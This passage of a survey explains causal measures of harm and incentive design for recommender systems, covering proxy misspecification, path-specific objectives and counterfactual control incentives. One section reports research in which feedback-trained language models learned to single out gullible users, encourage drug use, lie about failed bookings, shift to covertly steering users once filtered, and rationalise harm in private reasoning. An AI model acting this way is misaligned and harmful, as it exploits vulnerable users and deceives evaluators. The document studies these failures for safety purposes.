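Beckers and colleagues use a default utility in place of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if

- her utility is lower than the default utility, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if the alternative would not in fact have left the principal even worse off. "Caused" follows a definition of Halpern's, which lets us hold some variables at their actual values when we ask what the alternative would have led to.

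Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path. It would hit that car in 8 seconds, but Bob, the driver of the self-driving car, would need 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury. His utility is 0.5, compared with 1 if he were unhurt and 0 if the cars had collided. In this example, the default utility is 1.

Bob's utility is below the default, so the first condition holds. For the second, we change the car's action but hold fixed that it didn't hit the stationary car. Bob would then be unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury, and the car harmed him. But if we don't hold that fixed, the cars would have collided without the steering, which would have been worse, so the harm isn't strict. Bob might argue that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle in time.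 If he is right and we add that option to the model, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't determine who is right, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the car could have done.

Holding variables fixed is useful when one harm prevents another. Suppose that if our recommender didn't exist, its users would read equally inflammatory posts on a rival site, so it makes nobody worse off than they would be without it. Most of us would still say that it harms them, just as a thief harms his victim even if a second thief was waiting. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the users aren't on the rival site, and the recommender then counts as harming them. Richens and colleagues can reach the same result by counting only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too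 much freedom to choose the answer.

The strongest counterexample to the definition comes from Richens and colleagues. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, then with a rescue attempt neither of them shoots and the soldier lives. Under the definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier by staying on the bank, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. The harm even counts as strict, because a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off.

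Richens and colleagues' measure seems better for judging a recommender's policy, because it gives an amount and connects directly to the outcome test. Beckers and colleagues' definition is closer to how people assign responsibility after an accident, at least when no sharpshooters are involved.

### What the agent's utility leaves out

At $b=0$ the motive test gives no answer, because the agent has nothing to gain or lose from its users' wellbeing. An auditor might find that reassuring. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show why it shouldn't be. In their model, the state of the world, $s$, is a list of $L$ attributes that the principal cares about, and they assume the following:

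- The principal's utility $V(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- A state is possible only if $C(s) \leq 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. This represents limited resources.
- Each attribute has a minimum level.
- The agent maximises a proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in some of the attributes and ignores the others. Over time, it pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

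They prove that if the state settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one settled above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its highest level.

Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The principal's utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and wellbeing is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. To add some numbers, suppose each attribute has a minimum of 0 and they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue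 and engagement quality, the principal's utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The agent continues until diversity and wellbeing are at 0 and the other two are at about 7.1. The principal's utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, although somebody who checked the system halfway would have seen an improvement.

Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always bad for the principal. If $V$ and $C$ both depended only on the sum of the attributes, the agent would trade them one for one and the principal would lose nothing. A second theorem gives the exact condition for serious losses. For each level $u$, take all the states that satisfy $C(s) \leq 0$ and give the principal at least $u$. If this set is compact for every $u$, then optimising any such proxy eventually brings the principal's utility down to any level we name, provided that an omitted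 attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some $u$, there is a proxy for which this guarantee fails. Roughly, compactness means that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad for the principal. (The recommender example can't produce unlimited losses. Its constraint uses squares, so a negative amount of diversity would use up resources instead of freeing them.)

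The path test correctly finds no control incentive on an omitted attribute. The attribute falls as a side effect because it competes with everything the agent wants. In our recommender, this competition would correspond to a negative $a$ with $b=0$, which is why the $(-1,0)$ recommender lowers wellbeing.

How worrying this is depends on the assumption that every attribute competes with every other. At $(1,0)$ the agent also ignores wellbeing, but wellbeing rises because constructive posts happen to increase engagement. The theorem shows that once a system has made every improvement that doesn't reduce another attribute, further gains in the proxy must reduce some attribute, and the system gives up least by reducing those it ignores. It doesn't show that cases like $(1,0)$, where an ignored attribute improves anyway, are rare.

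Designers can't easily list everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward design to contracts between people, which also leave things out, and argues that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem, not just the result of poor engineering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the agent holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, gains in a suitable proxy are also gains for the principal, but the agent must know which attributes were omitted. Alternatively, the principal can keep revising the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the principal can respond.

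### One system, different users

A system can also help some people and undermine others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get positive ratings from users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the conversations these users rated highest and lowest, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

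The 128,000 opening situations fell into four groups:

| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs | Encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
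| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

At first, every simulated user in these experiments rewarded the model's harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for users who want help with a personal problem. So for those conversations, Williams and colleagues had most users give sensible ratings. The rest, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the model, gave high ratings when it encouraged their harmful behaviour. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and encourage that behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

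An outcome test on the average user could easily miss this. Suppose a chatbot raises the wellbeing of 98 of every 100 users by one unit and lowers that of the other two by ten units. Average wellbeing rises by 0.78, so the chatbot passes. By Richens and colleagues' measure, the benefit is 0.98 and the harm is 0.2, which at least shows that some users are worse off. The motive test has no single result, because $b$ is positive for most users and negative for the vulnerable ones. We have to apply both tests to each group separately, which requires knowing who the groups are. A diagram wouldn't identify them. It would have an arrow from the user's character to the chatbot's reply, but so would the diagram of a chatbot that used the same information to give vulnerable users extra care.

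Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing in standard safety training data didn't reduce it much, even at 75% of the data, but did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

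When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in private before it replied, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They are reluctant to draw conclusions about what the model intended, since other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. This is at least a reason not to run the motive test by asking the system about its motives.

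The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit users who reward harmful advice, but they don't show how common such users are. The behaviour did appear in more than one model, including several sizes of Google's Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models trained on human ratings learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

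### The probability of helping

An auditor will often know the sign of a motive without knowing how large the competing effects are. Suppose she knows that $b = 1$, so the recommender gains from its users' wellbeing, but knows only that $a$ lies somewhere between $-2$ and $1$, with every value equally likely. The recommender is certain to pass the motive test. It passes the outcome test, against the default posts, if $a + 1$ is positive:

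$$\Pr(a > -1) = \frac{1-(-1)}{1-(-2)} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The recommender raises wellbeing by one unit with probability $\tfrac23$ and lowers it by one unit with probability $\tfrac13$, so the expected change is $+\tfrac13$. If the auditor cares only about the expected change, she should prefer the recommender to the default posts. If she gives harm more than twice the weight of benefit, she should keep the default. Because $a$ is the same for everybody in this model, $\tfrac13$ is the probability that all users will be worse off, not the share of users who will be.

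The answer also depends heavily on the range of $a$ she starts with. If $a$ could be as low as $-4$, the probability of helping would fall to $\tfrac25$ and the expected change in wellbeing would be $-\tfrac15$. The default posts would then be the better choice, even though the motive would be just as good.

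## Estimating the parameters or removing the path

An auditor who doesn't know $a$ can run an experiment to estimate it. Designers can instead change the reward so that the recommender gains nothing through its users' wellbeing. They then don't need to know whether happier users engage more or less, but they still need to separate the direct effect of posts from the effect through wellbeing.

### What a randomised experiment can identify

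Suppose we show each user one of the three tones at random and measure wellbeing and engagement. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the tone. Average wellbeing in each group estimates $\mathbb{E}[H_d]$, so the experiment identifies the sign and size of the tone's total effect on wellbeing. Average engagement estimates $\mathbb{E}[U_d]$, and so $a+b$.

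This is enough to predict what an optimal recommender would do to its users before anyone builds it. We find the tone with the highest engagement and look up the corresponding wellbeing. This distinguishes the $(-0.5, 1)$ recommender from the $(-2, 1)$ one, which signs on the arrows couldn't do. If the recommender can observe something about its users, we have to repeat the comparison for each kind of user it can recognise.

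The experiment doesn't identify $b$, which we need for the natural indirect effect and the motive test. Tone and wellbeing always move together in the running example, so every way of splitting $a+b$ fits the results equally well.

Comparing users who saw the same posts can give the wrong estimate of $b$ if something else affects both wellbeing and engagement. Suppose wellbeing also depends on the weather, with $H = D + N$, where $N$ is $+1$ on sunny days and $-1$ on rainy ones. Sunny days also take people away from their screens, so $U = aD + bH - 2N$. If $(a, b) = (-0.5, 1)$, the experiment correctly shows that each step towards constructive posts raises wellbeing by 1 and engagement by 0.5. But among users who saw the same posts, those with sunshine have 2 more units of wellbeing and 2 fewer units of engagement. An analyst who ignored the weather would conclude that $b = -1$ and therefore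 that $a = 1.5$. She would misidentify the recommender's motive even though she had correctly measured its effects on users.

Randomising the tone can't prevent this mistake, because it doesn't break the link between weather and wellbeing. The analyst could compare only users with the same weather, or run a second experiment that changes wellbeing without changing the posts. If a small gift raises wellbeing by one unit and affects engagement in no other way, the change in engagement is $b$. But the gift may also affect engagement directly, since people might visit a site more often simply because it gave them something.

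### Experiments on political feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on real Twitter feeds. It compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for each user with the posts the same user would have seen in reverse chronological order. Among political posts, 46% of the algorithm's choices expressed hostility towards an opposing group, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

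*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then reranked participants' feeds to show more or fewer of them. Seeing fewer of these posts made participants feel warmer towards the other party and seeing more made them feel colder, each by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

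The first study compares an engagement-maximising policy with a baseline, and the second varies $D$ and measures one aspect of $H$. Together they suggest that ranking by engagement makes people more hostile to their opponents than a chronological feed would. This is an inference, because the first study measured reactions to particular posts and the second changed exposure by an amount the experimenters chose.

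Neither study shows whether the platform has an incentive to make users hostile. Hostile users may engage more, which would benefit the platform. Or hostile posts may simply attract attention, and the resulting hostility does not benefit the platform. Testing this would require changing users' feelings without changing the posts they see.

### Learning the numbers from an agent

A capable agent may already have learned the parameters we don't know. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. It also shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's choices.

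An agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing how a coin landed, and we don't know the probability of heads, $p$. We tell the agent that, with probability $q$, somebody will turn the coin to tails before checking the guess. As we raise $q$, the agent switches its guess from heads to tails when $(1-q)p = \tfrac12$. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p = 0.8$.

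The proof uses many such switching points to recover both the arrows and the probabilities, so the result includes signs and magnitudes. It holds for almost all models, under these assumptions:

- The agent chooses optimally under every mixture of "local" changes, which are changes that alter a variable without looking at any other variable.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and we know its utility function.
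- The decision doesn't affect utility through anything in the environment.

If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. Weak causal links may then be missed entirely.

The recommender violates the last assumption, because its posts affect engagement through wellbeing. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such cases. Knowing the utility function also seems to assume what we want to find out, since $a$ and $b$ are part of it. We can avoid this by treating clicks as an ordinary variable that depends on tone and wellbeing, and defining utility as the number of clicks. The utility function is then known, and $a$ and $b$ describe the environment.

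To see what we could learn, suppose that with probability $q$ something reverses users' feelings, so that posts that would have cheered them up upset them instead. The average gain from moving the tone one step towards constructive is then

$$a + b(1-2q).$$

At $(-0.5, 1)$ the agent shows constructive posts until $q$ reaches $0.25$ and inflammatory posts after that. The switching point gives $a/b = 2q - 1 = -0.5$. We don't learn the size of $a$ or $b$, because doubling both wouldn't change any choice. At $(2, -1)$ the agent never switches, so varying $q$ tells us only that the direct effect dominates.

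The relabelled world, in which constructive posts make people feel worse and people who feel worse engage more, would produce the same switch. To distinguish the two worlds, we need a change that affects only one end of the wellbeing scale. For $(0, 1)$, if everyone who would have been happy becomes miserable, both constructive and inflammatory posts earn $-1$ in the original world, so the default mix, which earns 0, is the agent's best choice. In the relabelled world, both earn 1, so the default mix is the agent's worst choice. The agent's behaviour therefore reveals the direction, but only to somebody who can tell which users are happy and describe the change to the agent.

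*General agents contain world models* uses many goals in place of many environments. There, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, and whose probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, their method recovers it with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

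For $P = 0.5$, the estimate is within $0.1$ of the true value if the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 steps. But for $P = 0.001$, even a perfect agent has an error bound of about $0.0045$ on the same goals, more than four times the probability. The method could therefore miss serious harm that a kind of post causes only very rarely.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals and observes which it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often an inflammatory post upsets a user, and the true figure is 32%. We let the agent aim for either exactly $r$ upset users out of nine or exactly $r+1$. A perfect agent prefers the larger number when $r$ is 0, 1 or 2, and the smaller number when $r$ is 3 or more. A version of the method in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability from this switching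 point as $(3 + 0.5)/10 = 0.35$.

Richens, Abel and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as agents became able to pursue longer goals. No method can recover any of the probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal without encoding them. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click comes close to this case.

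The recovered probabilities also may not determine which way the arrows point. If wellbeing and clicks change in the same step, the probabilities generally fit a world where wellbeing causes clicks as well as they fit one where clicks cause wellbeing. An agent can pursue many goals in one environment without knowing which is true, but it needs to know in order to adapt when the environment changes.

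Lu and colleagues point out that no single guarantee can cover everything a real agent does. They prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses deterministically from its current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time. For a certified transition, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P),$$

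which for nine trials, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$ comes to about $0.09$. But their algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks that the agent's choices are consistent with it. This can show that an agent understands an effect somebody has already measured. It can't certify an estimate of an effect that nobody has measured.

For now, these methods are of limited use to the designer of a new feed, who doesn't yet have a capable agent to question. According to Ceriscioli's *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (2026), determining when such methods work is an open research problem. An agent that performs poorly may also have false beliefs about its environment, and Ceriscioli suggests studying those too, for instance to find out what an agent considers safe to manipulate.

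### Rewarding predicted clicks

The other option is to remove the path through wellbeing from the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separately trained model predicts what a user would click on with her original opinions, so the recommender gains nothing by changing them. It is still rewarded for finding posts that she would like.

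In the running example, the prediction keeps wellbeing at its default level of 0, so the reward becomes

$$aD + b \cdot 0 = aD.$$

The control incentive on wellbeing disappears whatever the sign of $b$, but the agent now follows $a$ alone:

| $(a,b)$ | $H$ when rewarded for actual engagement | $H$ when rewarded for predicted engagement | Actual engagement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.5, 1)$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $0.5$, then $-0.5$ |
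| $(0.5, -1)$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $0.5$, then $-0.5$ |
| $(2, -1)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $1$, then $1$ |
| $(-2, 1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$, then $1$ |

At $(-0.5, 1)$ the redesign turns a recommender that helps its users into one that makes them miserable. The recommender showed constructive posts only because happier users engage more, and the redesign removes that incentive. It also lowers engagement, so it hurts the company as well as its users.

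At $(0.5, -1)$ the same redesign stops the recommender from harming its users. If we again pick the angle of $(a,b)$ at random, the redesign reverses the agent's effect on wellbeing in a quarter of cases. Half of those reversals are for the worse, so the chance that wellbeing rises is still one half.

The redesign helps once the agent becomes more capable. With it, the $(2, -1)$ recommender has no reason to make its users miserable, even if it finds a separate way to change their mood. But it also has no reason to protect their wellbeing, which becomes one more attribute that the reward omits and the agent may sacrifice.

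The designers don't need the sign of $b$, but they do need to predict $aD$. If they train the predictor on ordinary records, in which wellbeing always moves with tone, it may learn $(a+b)D$, which would make the redesigned reward the same as the old one. Everitt and colleagues warn that the prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, and suggest training the model on posts offered individually. This works if a single post doesn't change the user much before she decides whether to click.

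### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea to agents that make many decisions. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy for deliberate action to harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers divide the state of the world into a delicate part, $Z$, and a robust part, $S$, and reward the agent only for effects that don't pass through $Z$. The procedure for evaluating an action is as follows:

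1. Choose a default action and a policy for the agent's later decisions.
2. Estimate how $Z$ would develop after the default action. The estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation.
3. Simulate what follows from the action, but wherever $Z$ affects the robust state or the reward, use the estimate from step 2.
4. Score the action by the total simulated reward, and train the agent to maximise this score.

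To make the estimate in step 2, the designers can simulate a policy they trust, write a rule for how $Z$ usually changes, or keep $Z$ at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first option the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can get through only by pushing that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so. When the person's position is treated as the delicate state and held at "on the path", the agent calculates no gain from pushing and takes the long way.

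The agent still reacts to the person's actual position. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that took a random action one time in ten and so sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When this happened, the agent took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. By the same logic, it would have had no reason to pull the person out.

The second experiment simulated a feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replaced the worst. The designers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, and used the path-specific score to decide which recommenders to copy.

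All three ways of estimating $Z$ reduced the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even with a recommender that chose articles at random, because in this simulation people come to like what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which speeds up the drift whether or not the recommender is rewarded for it.

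Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. If the posts that most interest a user also radicalise her, for example, a recommender with no incentive to change her views will change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single example can show instability, but that there is no general way to prove stability.

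A path-specific objective differs from an impact penalty. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) describes an agent with an impact measure as trying to avoid change, and one with a path-specific objective as not trying to cause it. At $(1, 0)$, a large enough impact penalty makes the recommender show the default posts, whereas a path-specific objective leaves it free to show the constructive posts it preferred anyway.

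Path-specific objectives are also hard to estimate when an agent's actions have effects over several steps. Suppose today's posts change how much free time a user has tomorrow, and free time affects both her clicks and her wellbeing. The objective depends on what her clicks would be given her free time after the agent's posts, and what her wellbeing would be given her free time after the default posts. No experiment can give one user both amounts of free time, so designers have to rely on further assumptions or on a simulator that lets them set each value separately.

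### Influence without an incentive

An error in the estimate can bring the manipulation back, even in a single decision. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them weapons. If a strong opponent beats a new player with an expensive weapon, the player overrates that weapon and buys it. To remove the incentive, the designers reward the system for the purchases it would predict if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

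This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and an equally good but flashier and more expensive sword. Both opponents teach the player how to use a sword, and only the player's ranking of the two swords differs. Once the original ranking is restored, the system predicts the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it has no reason to prefer the flashy opponent.

If the opponent has a flashy mace instead of a flashy sword, the player comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. The system needs to predict what she would buy if she had learned to use a mace but hadn't changed her ranking, and it never sees such a player. Its records fit two explanations equally well: she buys the mace because she overrates it, or because she knows how to use it. If the system learns the second explanation, restoring her ranking doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps pushing the mace.

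The recommender has the same difficulty if constructive posts both arouse curiosity and improve wellbeing. A predictor that attributes all engagement to curiosity fits every record, and holding wellbeing fixed doesn't change its predictions. More varied data might help, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that the missing combination may occur only in unusual people. In their example, an artist who doesn't care which weapon is stronger buys the mace for its looks, and the system then bases its treatment of every player on her.

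One of the framework's developers replied that having no control incentive had never meant having no influence, and that they had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

Koen Holtman, who has designed similar agents, defended the approach while accepting that it only "suppresses" an incentive. In his example, a site suggests five posts one at a time, and a user leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but after reading it she clicks on every later panda post. Five panda posts would get 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. An agent that ignores its effect on her opinions expects only about 0.66 clicks from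 the panda posts, so it shows cats. The redesign prevents this manipulation if the agent's model of her original opinions is accurate, but Holtman doubts that a real site could build such a model from one user's clicks.

Holtman objects that Armstrong and Gorman's diagram of the game leaves out other ways an opponent can affect purchases, such as stealing the player's possessions so that she has to replace them. He would restore the direct arrow for these effects, add the player's knowledge as a separate variable, and hold both that and her ranking at their original values. This deals with the mace, but the designers have to know about each such variable in advance, and Armstrong and Gorman complain that these variables are often only implicit in the diagram. Holding each one fixed also makes the system less able to increase sales. Holtman accepts this, and remarks that if the aim is to weaken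 that ability, choosing opponents at random would be easier.
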